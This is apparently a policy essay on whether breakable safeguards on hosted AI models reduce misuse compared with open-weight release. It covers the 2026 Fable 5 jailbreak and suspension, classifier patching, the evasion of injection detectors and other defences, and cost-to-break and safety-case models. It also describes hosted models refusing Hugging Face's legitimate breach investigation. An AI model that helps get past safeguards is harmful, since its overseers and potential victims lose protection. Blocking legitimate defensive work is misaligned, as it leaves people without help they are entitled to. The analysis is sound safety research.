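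This reply applies better to some attackers than to others. A novice who needs guidance at every stage of a project will leave a long trail of requests, but an expert who wants an hour's help with one difficult step won't, and the orthopoxvirus application shows how much a capable model can do in an hour. Even a long trail only gives the provider a chance to intervene. The Malian consultant used Claude as the main engineering workforce for a national surveillance system, which must have involved a lot of requests, and still finished enough of it for the agency to use.

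Even when monitoring works, reviewers still have to make difficult judgements about whom to ban. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Banning everyone would have stopped the few worrying projects, but also many harmless ones. The company concludes that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to users whose legitimacy it has checked.

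### Can hosts of open-weight models do the same?

Nobody monitors a private copy by default, but the largest open-weight models need more computing power than most people have, so many of their users depend on a host. A host can flag and ban its users just as Anthropic does. *Open-weight AI models are unmonitorable, unguardrailed, and getting very good* acknowledges that hosted models may be an exception to its claim that open-weight models have no monitoring layer.

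Some evidence suggests that hosts of these models can keep the necessary records. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly passed some Kimi customers' requests to Claude and saved at least part of the resulting exchanges. It also says that Xiaomi, another developer of open-weight models, stored its users' full requests and the answers. By Anthropic's account, both companies wanted the material for training. A company that can store conversations for training can also search them for signs of misuse.

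Some of the requests that Moonshot passed on to Anthropic came from a user Anthropic believes was affiliated with the Chinese military. The user was analysing footage from hundreds of cameras to see whether one person was behaving abnormally, and thought that Kimi was doing the work. Anthropic could see this only because the requests had reached its servers.

A user banned by one host can still go to another that offers the same model. If ten hosts applied the hypothetical rule of 50 flags per account without sharing information, someone with one account at each could trigger 500 flags before losing access to all ten. Hosts could reduce this problem by sharing information about banned users, as Anthropic already shares some of its findings with other AI companies. But banned users could still access the model if even one host ignored the warnings.

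Hosts may also not know who their users are. Many of the Xiaomi conversations came through routing services, which pass their customers' requests on to various models. The host may be able to identify only the routing service. It could cut off the whole service, which would also block all the other customers, or rely on the service to find the person responsible. Closed providers have the same problem with resellers, though they can forbid resale and refuse to supply the model to anyone who breaks the rule.

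Users who can't afford the hardware can also rent it and run their own copy. The company that owns the machines would normally know who was paying and how much computing they used, but not what they were asking the model. It could check the identity of anyone renting enough chips to run a very large model. The record would be useful if something went wrong, but it wouldn't distinguish a hospital from someone designing a weapon. If the customer ran a copy altered to remove refusals, there would be no refused requests to count.

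Hosts of very large open-weight models can monitor their users about as closely as a closed provider can, but they can't stop them from leaving. Their monitoring is most useful against people who lack the skill or money to run the model on a rented machine. That probably includes many novices for now, but fewer people will need a host if smaller models reach the abilities of today's largest ones.

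## Patching a safeguard and withdrawing a model

The provider of a hosted model can also change its safeguards after launch or take the model offline. When a provider improves a classifier, the new version screens every later request, including those from people who know how to get past the old one. A developer that has published a model's weights can't patch or withdraw the copies people already have. The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights* points out that a company can't un-publish a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

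People who reject the double-standard objection can therefore reply that a jailbreak of a hosted model is temporary, whereas a downloaded copy without refusals works for as long as anyone wants to use it. The events after the launch of Fable 5 in June 2026 are the best test of this reply so far.

### The suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards in the month before launch.

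Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way past those safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstructed what happened next from interviews with people on various sides. Amazon told Anthropic first. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and said he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

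Accounts of 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, and didn't explain the threat.

Shortly after 5 p.m., the Commerce Department imposed export controls. Anthropic now needed the government's approval before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national anywhere, use either model. This applied even to its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. They were offline by about 10 p.m., less than four days after the launch.

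Talks in Washington had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day, with a new classifier.

### How much others have confirmed

Independent reporting supports this outline. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, identifies Amazon as the source of the report and quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on his department's work with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The severity of the bypass is harder to establish because much of the evidence comes from Anthropic.

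Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued on 12 June, describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws the model found were minor and already known. On 30 June, the company added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic hadn't mentioned in its first statement. It still said the technique had produced only routine defensive work.

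Anthropic also gave the same tasks to other models. It reports that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration of the exploit.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, supports part of Anthropic's account. After Anthropic showed her the Amazon report, she told Axios that the researchers had asked the model the kinds of questions defenders normally ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. The comparison with other models still rests on Anthropic's own tests. Administration officials said that the bypass gave access to dangerous hacking abilities. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

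The evidence for the repair is also one-sided. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports Anthropic's claims that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. Lutnick's approval shows that the government was satisfied, but not necessarily with the classifier alone. *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5* cites a Financial Times report that he lifted the controls after Anthropic committed to finding and addressing future security risks.

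### What the case means for the objection

The suspension shows that hosting lets a company or government cut off all access to a model, which open release makes impossible. Within five hours of the order, everyone who might have used the bypass had lost access to the model. When they got it back less than three weeks later, the bypass had almost stopped working, if Anthropic's figure is right. If the company had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, an order three days later could have stopped it from distributing more, but people could have kept using the copies they had, and nobody could have made them install the new classifier.

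But the case also supports premise 1. Anthropic, government testers and private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and Amazon still found a way past them within days. By the official's account, Anthropic then resisted withdrawing the model until the government forced it to. The power to withdraw a model only protects people if somebody is willing to use it. Patching likewise depends on the company acting on reports, and Rich Barton-Cooper's report to xAI got only an automated reply.

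Anthropic's comparison with Kimi K2.7 also supports the marginal-risk version of the objection. If attackers could already get the same output from a downloadable model, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep that output from them, while depriving legitimate users of the whole model. About 100 cybersecurity leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order, partly because it took the best models away from defenders. However, the comparison covers only the tasks in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the bypass never reached the stronger hacking abilities that distinguish Fable 5's underlying model, so the comparison doesn't show that Fable 5 and Kimi K2.7 are equally dangerous.

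### How a provider patches a classifier

Patching starts when someone reports a jailbreak or the provider finds one in its own records. Anthropic says it keeps a 30-day record of conversations partly to study and fix jailbreaks. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

The provider then has to decide how urgent the problem is. The industry has no agreed way to do this, though Anthropic is drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale is based on factors such as how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities. Anthropic says it will start deploying preliminary defences against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it has confirmed their severity.

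Next, the provider retrains the classifier. Anthropic described this process in August, when it changed Fable 5's biology classifier to block fewer harmless questions. Its staff rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules about which requests to allow, consulted experts inside and outside the company, wrote new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier on them. They then checked that it still caught harmful requests and research with both harmful and legitimate uses. The work took several weeks. In the company's tests, Fable 5 then passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. A team trying to close a jailbreak could follow the same steps, with examples of the attack in the new training data.

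A few examples of a jailbreak may be enough to patch a safeguard against it. *Rapid Response* (2024), an early study of this approach, gave several defences a few examples of each jailbreak technique and measured how often the technique and variations on it still worked. Attacks succeeded less often as the defences received more examples. Fine-tuning a classifier generally worked best, and it handled variations much better than searching for fixed patterns of text did. But the defences differed in how many harmless requests they caused the model to refuse. If retraining needs so few examples, finding the attack and checking for side effects may account for much of the delay.

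Finally, the provider replaces the old classifier on its servers, and users don't have to install anything. But the change doesn't always reach everyone at once. Anthropic updated the biology classifier on its own apps and developer platform on 6 August, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud services to follow, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. If a provider released a jailbreak fix this way, attackers could keep using the jailbreak on the slower platforms unless the provider suspended access there.

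### Why similar attacks may still work

Anthropic's 99% figure applies to the specific technique Amazon reported. Patching one technique can leave similar ones usable, which is why AISI expected to find more jailbreaks like those OpenAI had blocked in GPT-5.6.

Programmers face a similar problem when they patch ordinary software. *P2Patch* (2026) describes an experiment in which one automated system patched software flaws and another attacked the patched programs. In 41 of 101 runs, the attacking system found a different way to exploit the same flaw after the patch had blocked the original attack. In four runs, it was still finding new ways when it reached the researchers' limit of four rounds. This is only an analogy, and closing every route past a classifier is probably harder, because a software flaw is a definite mistake that a programmer can eventually correct, while a classifier has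 to judge requests that people can word in countless ways.

A closer comparison comes from research on injection attacks, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *CAITLYN* (2026) presents a system that writes its own rules for detecting these attacks. In a test that assumed the attacker could read the rules, 38 rewritten attacks evaded detection. One update enabled the system to detect all 38 but raised its false-positive rate from 0.4% to 2.0%. The researchers used those same 38 attacks to make the update, so the result doesn't show how well the system would detect new rewrites.

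A provider also has to keep patching. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that a classifier eventually becomes ineffective without updates because attackers' methods change. But universal jailbreaks tend to change gradually, so a provider that regularly retrains its classifier has a reasonable chance of keeping up.

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) is less optimistic about repeatedly improving one detector, and recommends combining detectors that work in different ways. It cites research in which attackers who adapted to twelve published defences succeeded more than 90% of the time. Those attackers either had access to the model's internal calculations or could work out exactly which inputs the defence would block. Customers of a hosted model can search for those inputs only by trial and error, and may lose their accounts while doing so.

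Cybersecurity is especially difficult because ordinary debugging requests can resemble Amazon's technique. According to an analysis that Willison (2026) quoted during the suspension, developers can't remove a model's ability to find flaws without making it worse at fixing bugs. Anthropic's patch is consistent with that argument, since the company acknowledges that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

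Those drawbacks remained in the autumn. Anthropic still tells Fable 5 users to expect the system to pass many routine cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. In September, its list of the areas where its classifiers produced the fewest false positives included biology but not cybersecurity.

### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, the staff investigating the break-in at Hugging Face decided to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacking agents. This meant sending the models large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the staff first tried hosted models, but the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests.

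The staff then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. OpenAI confirms that Hugging Face was already using open models to reconstruct the attack when the two companies' security teams made contact.

The hosted models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable, "refused a large part of that work", according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The attack began on 9 July, so the investigators must have used Fable 5 after Anthropic had added the stricter classifier. The patch may not have caused the refusals, because Anthropic had designed the original safeguards to catch requests involving exploits, and Opus refused too. But the patch made Fable 5 more likely to block legitimate security work just before Hugging Face needed help with it.

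Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that defenders can't have their tools refuse to examine malicious code, or their accounts flagged, during an attack (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks argued that American companies have no reason to limit their models on tasks that Chinese models readily handle. He claimed that Kimi K3 fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

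Hugging Face said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised defenders to prepare for attacks by choosing and vetting a model they can run themselves. Running GLM-5.2 also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, on the company's own systems. With a hosted model, that data would have left those systems even if the model had answered every request.

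The investigation is good evidence that over-blocking can hinder defenders in an emergency. It doesn't show whether the safeguards do more harm than good overall, because nobody knows how many attacks they prevent. Attackers can also use GLM-5.2 to analyse malicious code. Verifying defenders may be better than removing the safeguards for everyone. Anthropic has a verification programme for people whose legitimate security work Opus blocks, but a company that applies after discovering a break-in may have to wait when it urgently needs help.

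### What open developers can do after release

Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after Fable 5 went offline, and cited the American order as evidence that customers couldn't rely on American models. Hugging Face's later use of the model shows why some customers value a copy that nobody can withdraw. But if researchers had found a serious danger in GLM-5.2, Z.ai couldn't have patched the copies people were already running.

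A developer in that position can train a safer successor. Many ordinary users will switch to it if it is more capable, but someone who wants the old model's dangerous abilities can keep using the old model. The developer can also warn companies that run the model for others, which can then patch their own classifiers or move to another model. Someone misusing a private copy can ignore the warning, and might learn from it what the model can do.

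The developer can also ask Hugging Face and cloud companies to remove the model and any altered versions. This would make the model harder to get or use for novices who hadn't downloaded it or didn't have the hardware to run it. It wouldn't affect private copies, which people could upload elsewhere. The hosts may also have no legal duty to agree. Willison notes that GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence, which allows anyone to copy and redistribute it.

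An open developer therefore needs stronger evidence before release than a hosted provider does, because it has fewer ways to correct a mistake. To get that evidence, it could offer the model only through its own servers for a few months, then publish the weights if no serious problem appears. Z.ai's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3 gave the company a little time for this kind of testing. But any classifiers the developer improved during the trial would stay on its servers when the weights were published. The trial would be most useful if it revealed a dangerous ability while the developer could still keep the weights private.

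## Whether partial protection is worth more than none

Attackers can break the safeguards of both hosted and open-weight models, so the dispute is about how much harm a breakable safeguard prevents. Regulators have good reason to distinguish a model whose safeguards stop most people who would misuse it from one whose safeguards stop nobody. But if a hosted model's safeguards prevent hardly any harm, regulators have little reason to count them in its favor.

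### What a cost to break prevents

A simple formula separates the quantities that matter:

expected harm = would-be attackers × share able to pay the cost to break × chance of success × harm per success

A breakable safeguard still stops attackers who lack the resources to break it. Account bans make breaking it harder, and patches restore the difficulty after somebody finds a jailbreak.

Suppose 1,000 people would each attempt one attack a year if they could get a model's help. Of these, 900 can spend up to $50 on breaking its safeguards, 90 can spend up to $500, nine can spend up to $5,000 and one can spend up to $50,000. Everyone who gets the help has a 1% chance of success, and each success does $10 million of damage. The table applies these invented figures to three costs of breaking the safeguards. One is near zero, for an open model that somebody else has already altered. FAR.AI estimated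 the other two, for Grok 4.5 and for the models it couldn't break.

| Cost to break | Attackers stopped | Attackers left | Expected successes a year | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | $100 million |
| $58 | 900 | 100 | 1 | $10 million |
| $14,000 | 999 | 1 | 0.01 | $100,000 |

Attackers can break the safeguards in all three cases, but the expected harm is 1,000 times greater when breaking them costs almost nothing than when it costs $14,000. A breakable safeguard can therefore still prevent most of the harm. How much it prevents depends on how many attackers can't afford to break it, and a small change in their budgets can greatly change that number. If each of the 900 poorest attackers had $60 instead of $50, a safeguard that cost $58 to break would stop nobody. The $14,000 result is less sensitive to small changes, since any cost between $5,001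 and $50,000 would stop the same 999 people.

An attacker's success depends on skill as well as money. AISI's specialists needed only hours to break safeguards that had withstood FAR.AI's search, so a skilled attacker with $50 may do better than an unskilled one with $5,000.

People also differ in how much effort they will make. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that criminals want easy money and avoid extra work when they can, which suggests that even a modest obstacle would deter some of them. But he also says that opportunistic attackers still do well with old software flaws, and that by September 2026 he had seen no rise in attacks using previously unknown ones. If he is right, many criminals don't yet need a capable model, so neither a strong safeguard nor an open release makes much difference to them. Other attackers have started experimenting with AI. In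 August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

### Skilled attackers, single catastrophes and published jailbreaks

The example gives every attacker the same chance of success, but those with more money probably also have more skill. Suppose the chance is 0.1% for each of the 900 poorest attackers, 1% for each of the next 90, 5% for each of the next nine and 50% for the richest. With no safeguard, we would expect 2.75 successes a year. A safeguard that cost attackers $58 to defeat would prevent about a third of them, and one that cost $14,000 would prevent about four-fifths, compared with 90% and 99.9% in the original example.

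The benefit shrinks much further if rich attackers also do more damage. If a successful attack by the richest attacker did 100 times as much harm as one by anyone else, a cost of $14,000 would prevent only about 4% of the expected harm. Someone who worries mainly about hostile states should therefore expect little from resistance to jailbreaks. That includes Amodei, whose main worry is an authoritarian government that builds more powerful AI than the United States.

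Another difficulty arises if a single success would be a catastrophe. The relevant figure is then the chance that at least one attacker succeeds:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance for each attacker)^(number of attackers)

If each attacker has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, a catastrophe is almost certain with 1,000 attackers and 63% likely with 100. A $58 safeguard that reduces the number of attackers from 1,000 to 100 therefore removes little more than a third of the risk. The $14,000 safeguard leaves one attacker and a 1% chance of catastrophe, so it removes nearly all of the risk.

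The weak safeguard looks better when attacks are much less likely to succeed. If each attacker has a one in 10,000 chance of success, stopping 900 of the 1,000 cuts the chance of a catastrophe from about 9.5% to 1%. Biological attacks may be closer to this case. Astral Codex Ten points out that the median number of deaths in the non-state incidents on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist attacks is zero. But that record predates capable AI, and the worry is that models will raise the chance of success.

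Even the strongest safeguard is vulnerable to a published jailbreak, which cuts the cost of getting past it for everyone until the provider patches it. Suppose somebody posts a free universal jailbreak for the $14,000 model and the provider takes ten days to block it. If the attacks in the original example are spread evenly over the year, about 27 people will make their attempt during those ten days, and the year's expected harm will rise from $100,000 to about $2.8 million. If the jailbreak worked all year, the expected harm would be $100 million. A published copy of an open model with its refusals removed has a similar effect to a free jailbreak, but nobody can patch it.

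### The cheapest model that can do the job

So far the attackers have had only one model to choose from. In practice, they can choose whichever model costs the least to break among those that can do the task. This strengthens the objectors' case. If Grok 4.5 could do a task as well as Fable 5, the 100 attackers who could afford to break Grok would use it, and Fable 5's stronger safeguards would stop none of them.

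*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* similarly argues that an attacker refused by one model will probably try others, so the security of the whole system depends greatly on the weakest frontier models available. FAR.AI didn't measure how often attackers switch, but in two of Anthropic's misuse cases the users did move to less protected models. FAR.AI adds that an attacker who tries several models may give up or attract attention before finding a weak one.

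The same reasoning limits what the objectors can conclude about open models. Suppose that Grok 4.5 is the cheapest capable model to break, at $58, and a developer publishes an equally capable open model. In the original example, the number of attackers who can get help then rises from 100 to 1,000. Grok's weak safeguards make the open release harmless only if nearly everyone who wants to misuse a model can already afford to break Grok. But if people can already download an equally capable model without refusals, publishing another adds no attackers. In terms of cost, the marginal-risk argument is that an open release adds risk only when it makes some dangerous ability cheaper to get.

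A model can match another at one task and fall behind at a related one. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports Z.ai's own comparison of GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos 5. On CyberGym, which tests finding software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests exploiting flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a six-hour test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. If these scores are right, GLM-5.3 is a good substitute for Mythos 5 in finding flaws but a poorer one in developing working attacks. Strong safeguards on Mythos 5 would then still restrict access to its greater ability to develop attacks, even though people could use GLM-5.3 to find flaws about as well.

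Attackers also have to pay to run a model. In November 2026, the testing company Vals tested models on multi-stage attacks against two simulated corporate networks, according to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*. DeepSeek's open-weight model completed 73% of the tasks on average, compared with 81% for Daybreak, an OpenAI cyber model available only to trusted partners. An attack cost $2 to $3 in computing with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol. Someone with $50 could make at least 16 attempts with DeepSeek but only one or two with GPT-6-Sol, even if breaking GPT-6-Sol's safeguards cost nothing. Defenders benefit just as much from the low price, and the head of Vals thinks it gives them a strong reason to choose open models.

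### How long the most capable models stay ahead

If the best open models trail the best hosted ones, safeguards on the hosted models can make the newest abilities harder to misuse until open models catch up. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put this gap at four to seven months for hacking. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

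The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 did about as well as hosted models released four months earlier. The higher one comes from a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months before. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and a model can stall for reasons unrelated to hacking skill.

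Safeguards did very little to limit the open models in these tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 also helped with offensive tasks without objection when AISI and CAISI tested it. In both cases, the model's lack of skill limited an attacker more than its safeguards did.

Estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI are similar. On its general index of AI capability, the best open models released since January 2026 have trailed by four months on average, a gap about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months. Barry found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier at hacking (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

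These estimates cover different skills and models, so they don't show a clear trend. AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed by the summer, but Epoch's later figure is at the top of AISI's range. CAISI put GLM-5.3 only about four months behind. Four to seven months is a reasonable summary of the cyber gap. AISI warns against applying its result to other abilities, so the gap for biology could be quite different.

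Models can also become much more capable within a few months. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences than its earlier ones. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

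AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. The results therefore don't show that Astra could break into a well-defended company, but they do show a large difference between two successive generations of OpenAI's models. An open model that trails by one generation may lack an ability that its hosted rivals have. Until it catches up, the hosted models' safeguards can limit access to an ability that the open model doesn't provide.

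### What defenders can do with the delay

AISI describes the gap between hosted and open models as time for defenders with access to the best hosted models to prepare. In the original example, about 83 people attempt an attack each month. If open models reach a dangerous ability four months after hosted ones, strong hosted safeguards hold off nearly all of the 333 attempts people would otherwise make in that time. With a seven-month gap, the number of attempts rises to 583.

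Attackers get the ability later anyway, so the lasting benefit depends on what defenders do in the meantime. If defenders repaired enough flaws to halve each attacker's chance of success, the expected harm after an equally capable open release would be $50 million a year, rather than the $100 million expected if they did nothing.

Mozilla used its early access to Claude Mythos Preview to fix flaws in its Firefox browser. The model found 271 of the flaws Mozilla repaired, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos*. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Mozilla's Bobby Holley argues that this kind of work favours defenders in the long run. When machines can find flaws that people can't, an attacker can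 profit from a single flaw that everybody else has missed, but if finding every flaw becomes easy, defenders can remove them before anyone exploits them.

The bug count overstates how many separate attacks Mozilla prevented. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that an attacker would have to combine some of these bugs with others to take over a browser. But the work was still valuable, because fixing one bug can block several possible attacks that depend on it.

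A security fix protects users only once they receive it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that its researchers had used GLM-5.3 to turn fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks, after Mozilla had published the fixes but before it had shipped them. This cost roughly $1,000 per release. In the imaginary population, only ten people could pay that much, although any of them could sell or share the result. Defenders therefore have to shorten the time between writing a fix and delivering it, or attackers can use an open model to turn the fix into an attack.

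Few organisations can respond as Mozilla did. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Governments can be slow too. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that intelligence leaders from the Five Eyes countries warned in June 2026 that AI would dramatically speed up cyber threats within months, but that infighting in Washington was holding up preparations.

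The delay also leaves out defenders whom the hosted providers don't trust with their best models. Clem Delangue of Hugging Face argues that the open models that help stop one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated. Both could be partly right if the strongest models went first to organisations that maintain widely used software, and to everyone else after fixes for the most serious flaws had reached users. Z.ai did a short version of this when it gave its security partners a two-week head start.

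Nathan Lambert, who defends open models partly by arguing that hosted ones are jailbroken too, has questioned how much the delay was worth. In the autumn of 2026 he wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. He said that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level and that, more than a month after its release, there was little public sign of serious harm. A rush of critical flaws in widely used software was then disclosed, which people in the industry called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his earlier view but says he is nervous about it. He still expects a difficult and expensive adjustment rather than collapse, but now thinks "fine" may understate the turbulence.

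The quiet month is weak evidence about the effects of an April leak. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Mozilla and others had been using Mythos Preview to repair software for more than four months. Attackers with a leaked copy in April would have faced software without those repairs. The October disclosures also don't show that open models caused the trouble, because disclosures rise when defenders search harder as well as when attackers do.

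Astral Codex Ten argues that the delay is useful mainly because it allows time for a warning. It estimates that closed models lead open ones by about six months, and it expects AI to make terrorists slightly more effective before it makes them vastly more effective. A small attack would then prompt governments to act before a large one became possible. The post acknowledges that AI may improve so quickly, and bioterrorists may be so rare, that no small attack comes first. Governments also can't recall published models, even after a small attack, so waiting for a warning is safer when those models are still far from the dangerous level.

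### Estimating the quantities in a safety case

A developer needs better figures than invented budgets to apply the expected-harm formula to a real model. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developer of a hosted model could build a safety case around breakable safeguards.

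One method measures how long it takes to break a model's safeguards. Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents a whole route to large-scale harm. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers to these requests from the safeguarded model. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. The result is a curve showing how much time each red-teamer spent evading the safeguards and how many requests they got answered.

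During this test, the developer tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds time to their scores, but lets them keep working so that they have more time to look for jailbreaks. A separate team estimates how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks. Experts adjust that estimate for methods the team can't legally try, such as using stolen identities.

The next step is to turn the extra time into an estimate of risk:

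R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful one, *p(t)* is the chance of success after an attacker spends time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. The integral averages the chance of success over patient and impatient attackers. It replaces two terms in the simpler formula, the share of attackers able to pay and the chance of success.

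Safeguards change *p(t)* by making the attacker take longer to reach the same point:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q)

An attacker who can use the model freely makes *Q* requests a day, so *r* requests take *r/Q* days. Evading the safeguards for those requests adds *E(r)* days. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a novice making five requests a day would have a 2% chance of success after 100 requests, or 20 days. If the safeguards add 40 days, the novice reaches that 2% chance on day 60, and a novice who gives up earlier doesn't reach it.

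The developer also estimates the risk if it doesn't offer the model, and subtracts this from the risk with the safeguarded model to find how much harm the model adds. If the same novice could reach a 2% chance in 50 days without the model, they would do better to ignore it, because evading the safeguards takes 40 days and an unrestricted model would save only 30. A breakable safeguard can therefore make a model useless to an attacker, as long as evading it takes more time than the model saves.

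Clymer and colleagues also simulate what happens if a universal jailbreak appears after launch. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the developer's limit because attackers need time to complete their projects. A developer that fixes the safeguards or restricts access within one month stays below the limit. The three-month figure comes from illustrative inputs. The researchers say a month would be too slow if an attacker could do serious damage within days. Many cyberattacks are that fast, so this kind of safety case suits long biological projects better.

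Most of the quantities are still guesses. The table sets out where each would come from and what evidence exists so far.

| Quantity | How the developer would estimate it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year, attackers' persistence and damage per success | Expert judgement | No direct measurements |
| Chance of success without the model | Expert judgement | Few serious past attempts to learn from in biology |
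| Chance of success with the unrestricted model, and useful requests per day | Expert judgement, informed by tests of dangerous abilities | Test scores, which don't translate directly into successful attacks |
| Time needed to evade safeguards | Red-team tests | AISI's expert hours and FAR.AI's search costs |
| Time lost to bans | A separate red team and expert judgement | Individual cases from Anthropic, but no rates |

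The researchers call their model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. A developer can deal with uncertainty by assuming the worst at each step, but the researchers warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly. The safety case also covers only novices, defined as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, so a low estimate would not apply to states. And the chance of success without the AI model has to include what attackers can already do with other AI models, or the estimate will not account for attackers switching to them.

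One of the safety case's claims is that the safeguards will stay in place throughout the deployment. The researchers support this by saying that nobody outside the company seems likely to be both willing and able to remove them. This is plausible for a hosted model but false for an open one like GLM-5.3. Once an altered copy is available, *E(r)* falls to almost zero, and the developer can't respond by restricting access.

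The developer of an open-weight model would need a different argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes a control safety case, which relies on measures to prevent misuse, from an inability safety case, which relies on the model's lack of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss supports an inability case, and filtering biological data could support one for a more capable model.

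Clymer and colleagues mention that a developer could also argue that society's defences have improved enough to make misuse tolerable. Better defences would make each attack less likely to succeed or less damaging, even if breaking the model took no effort. For an open model with GLM-5.3's hacking abilities, the developer would need to show that repairs like Mozilla's had reached the users of far more software than Firefox.

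## Whether the rules apply one standard or two

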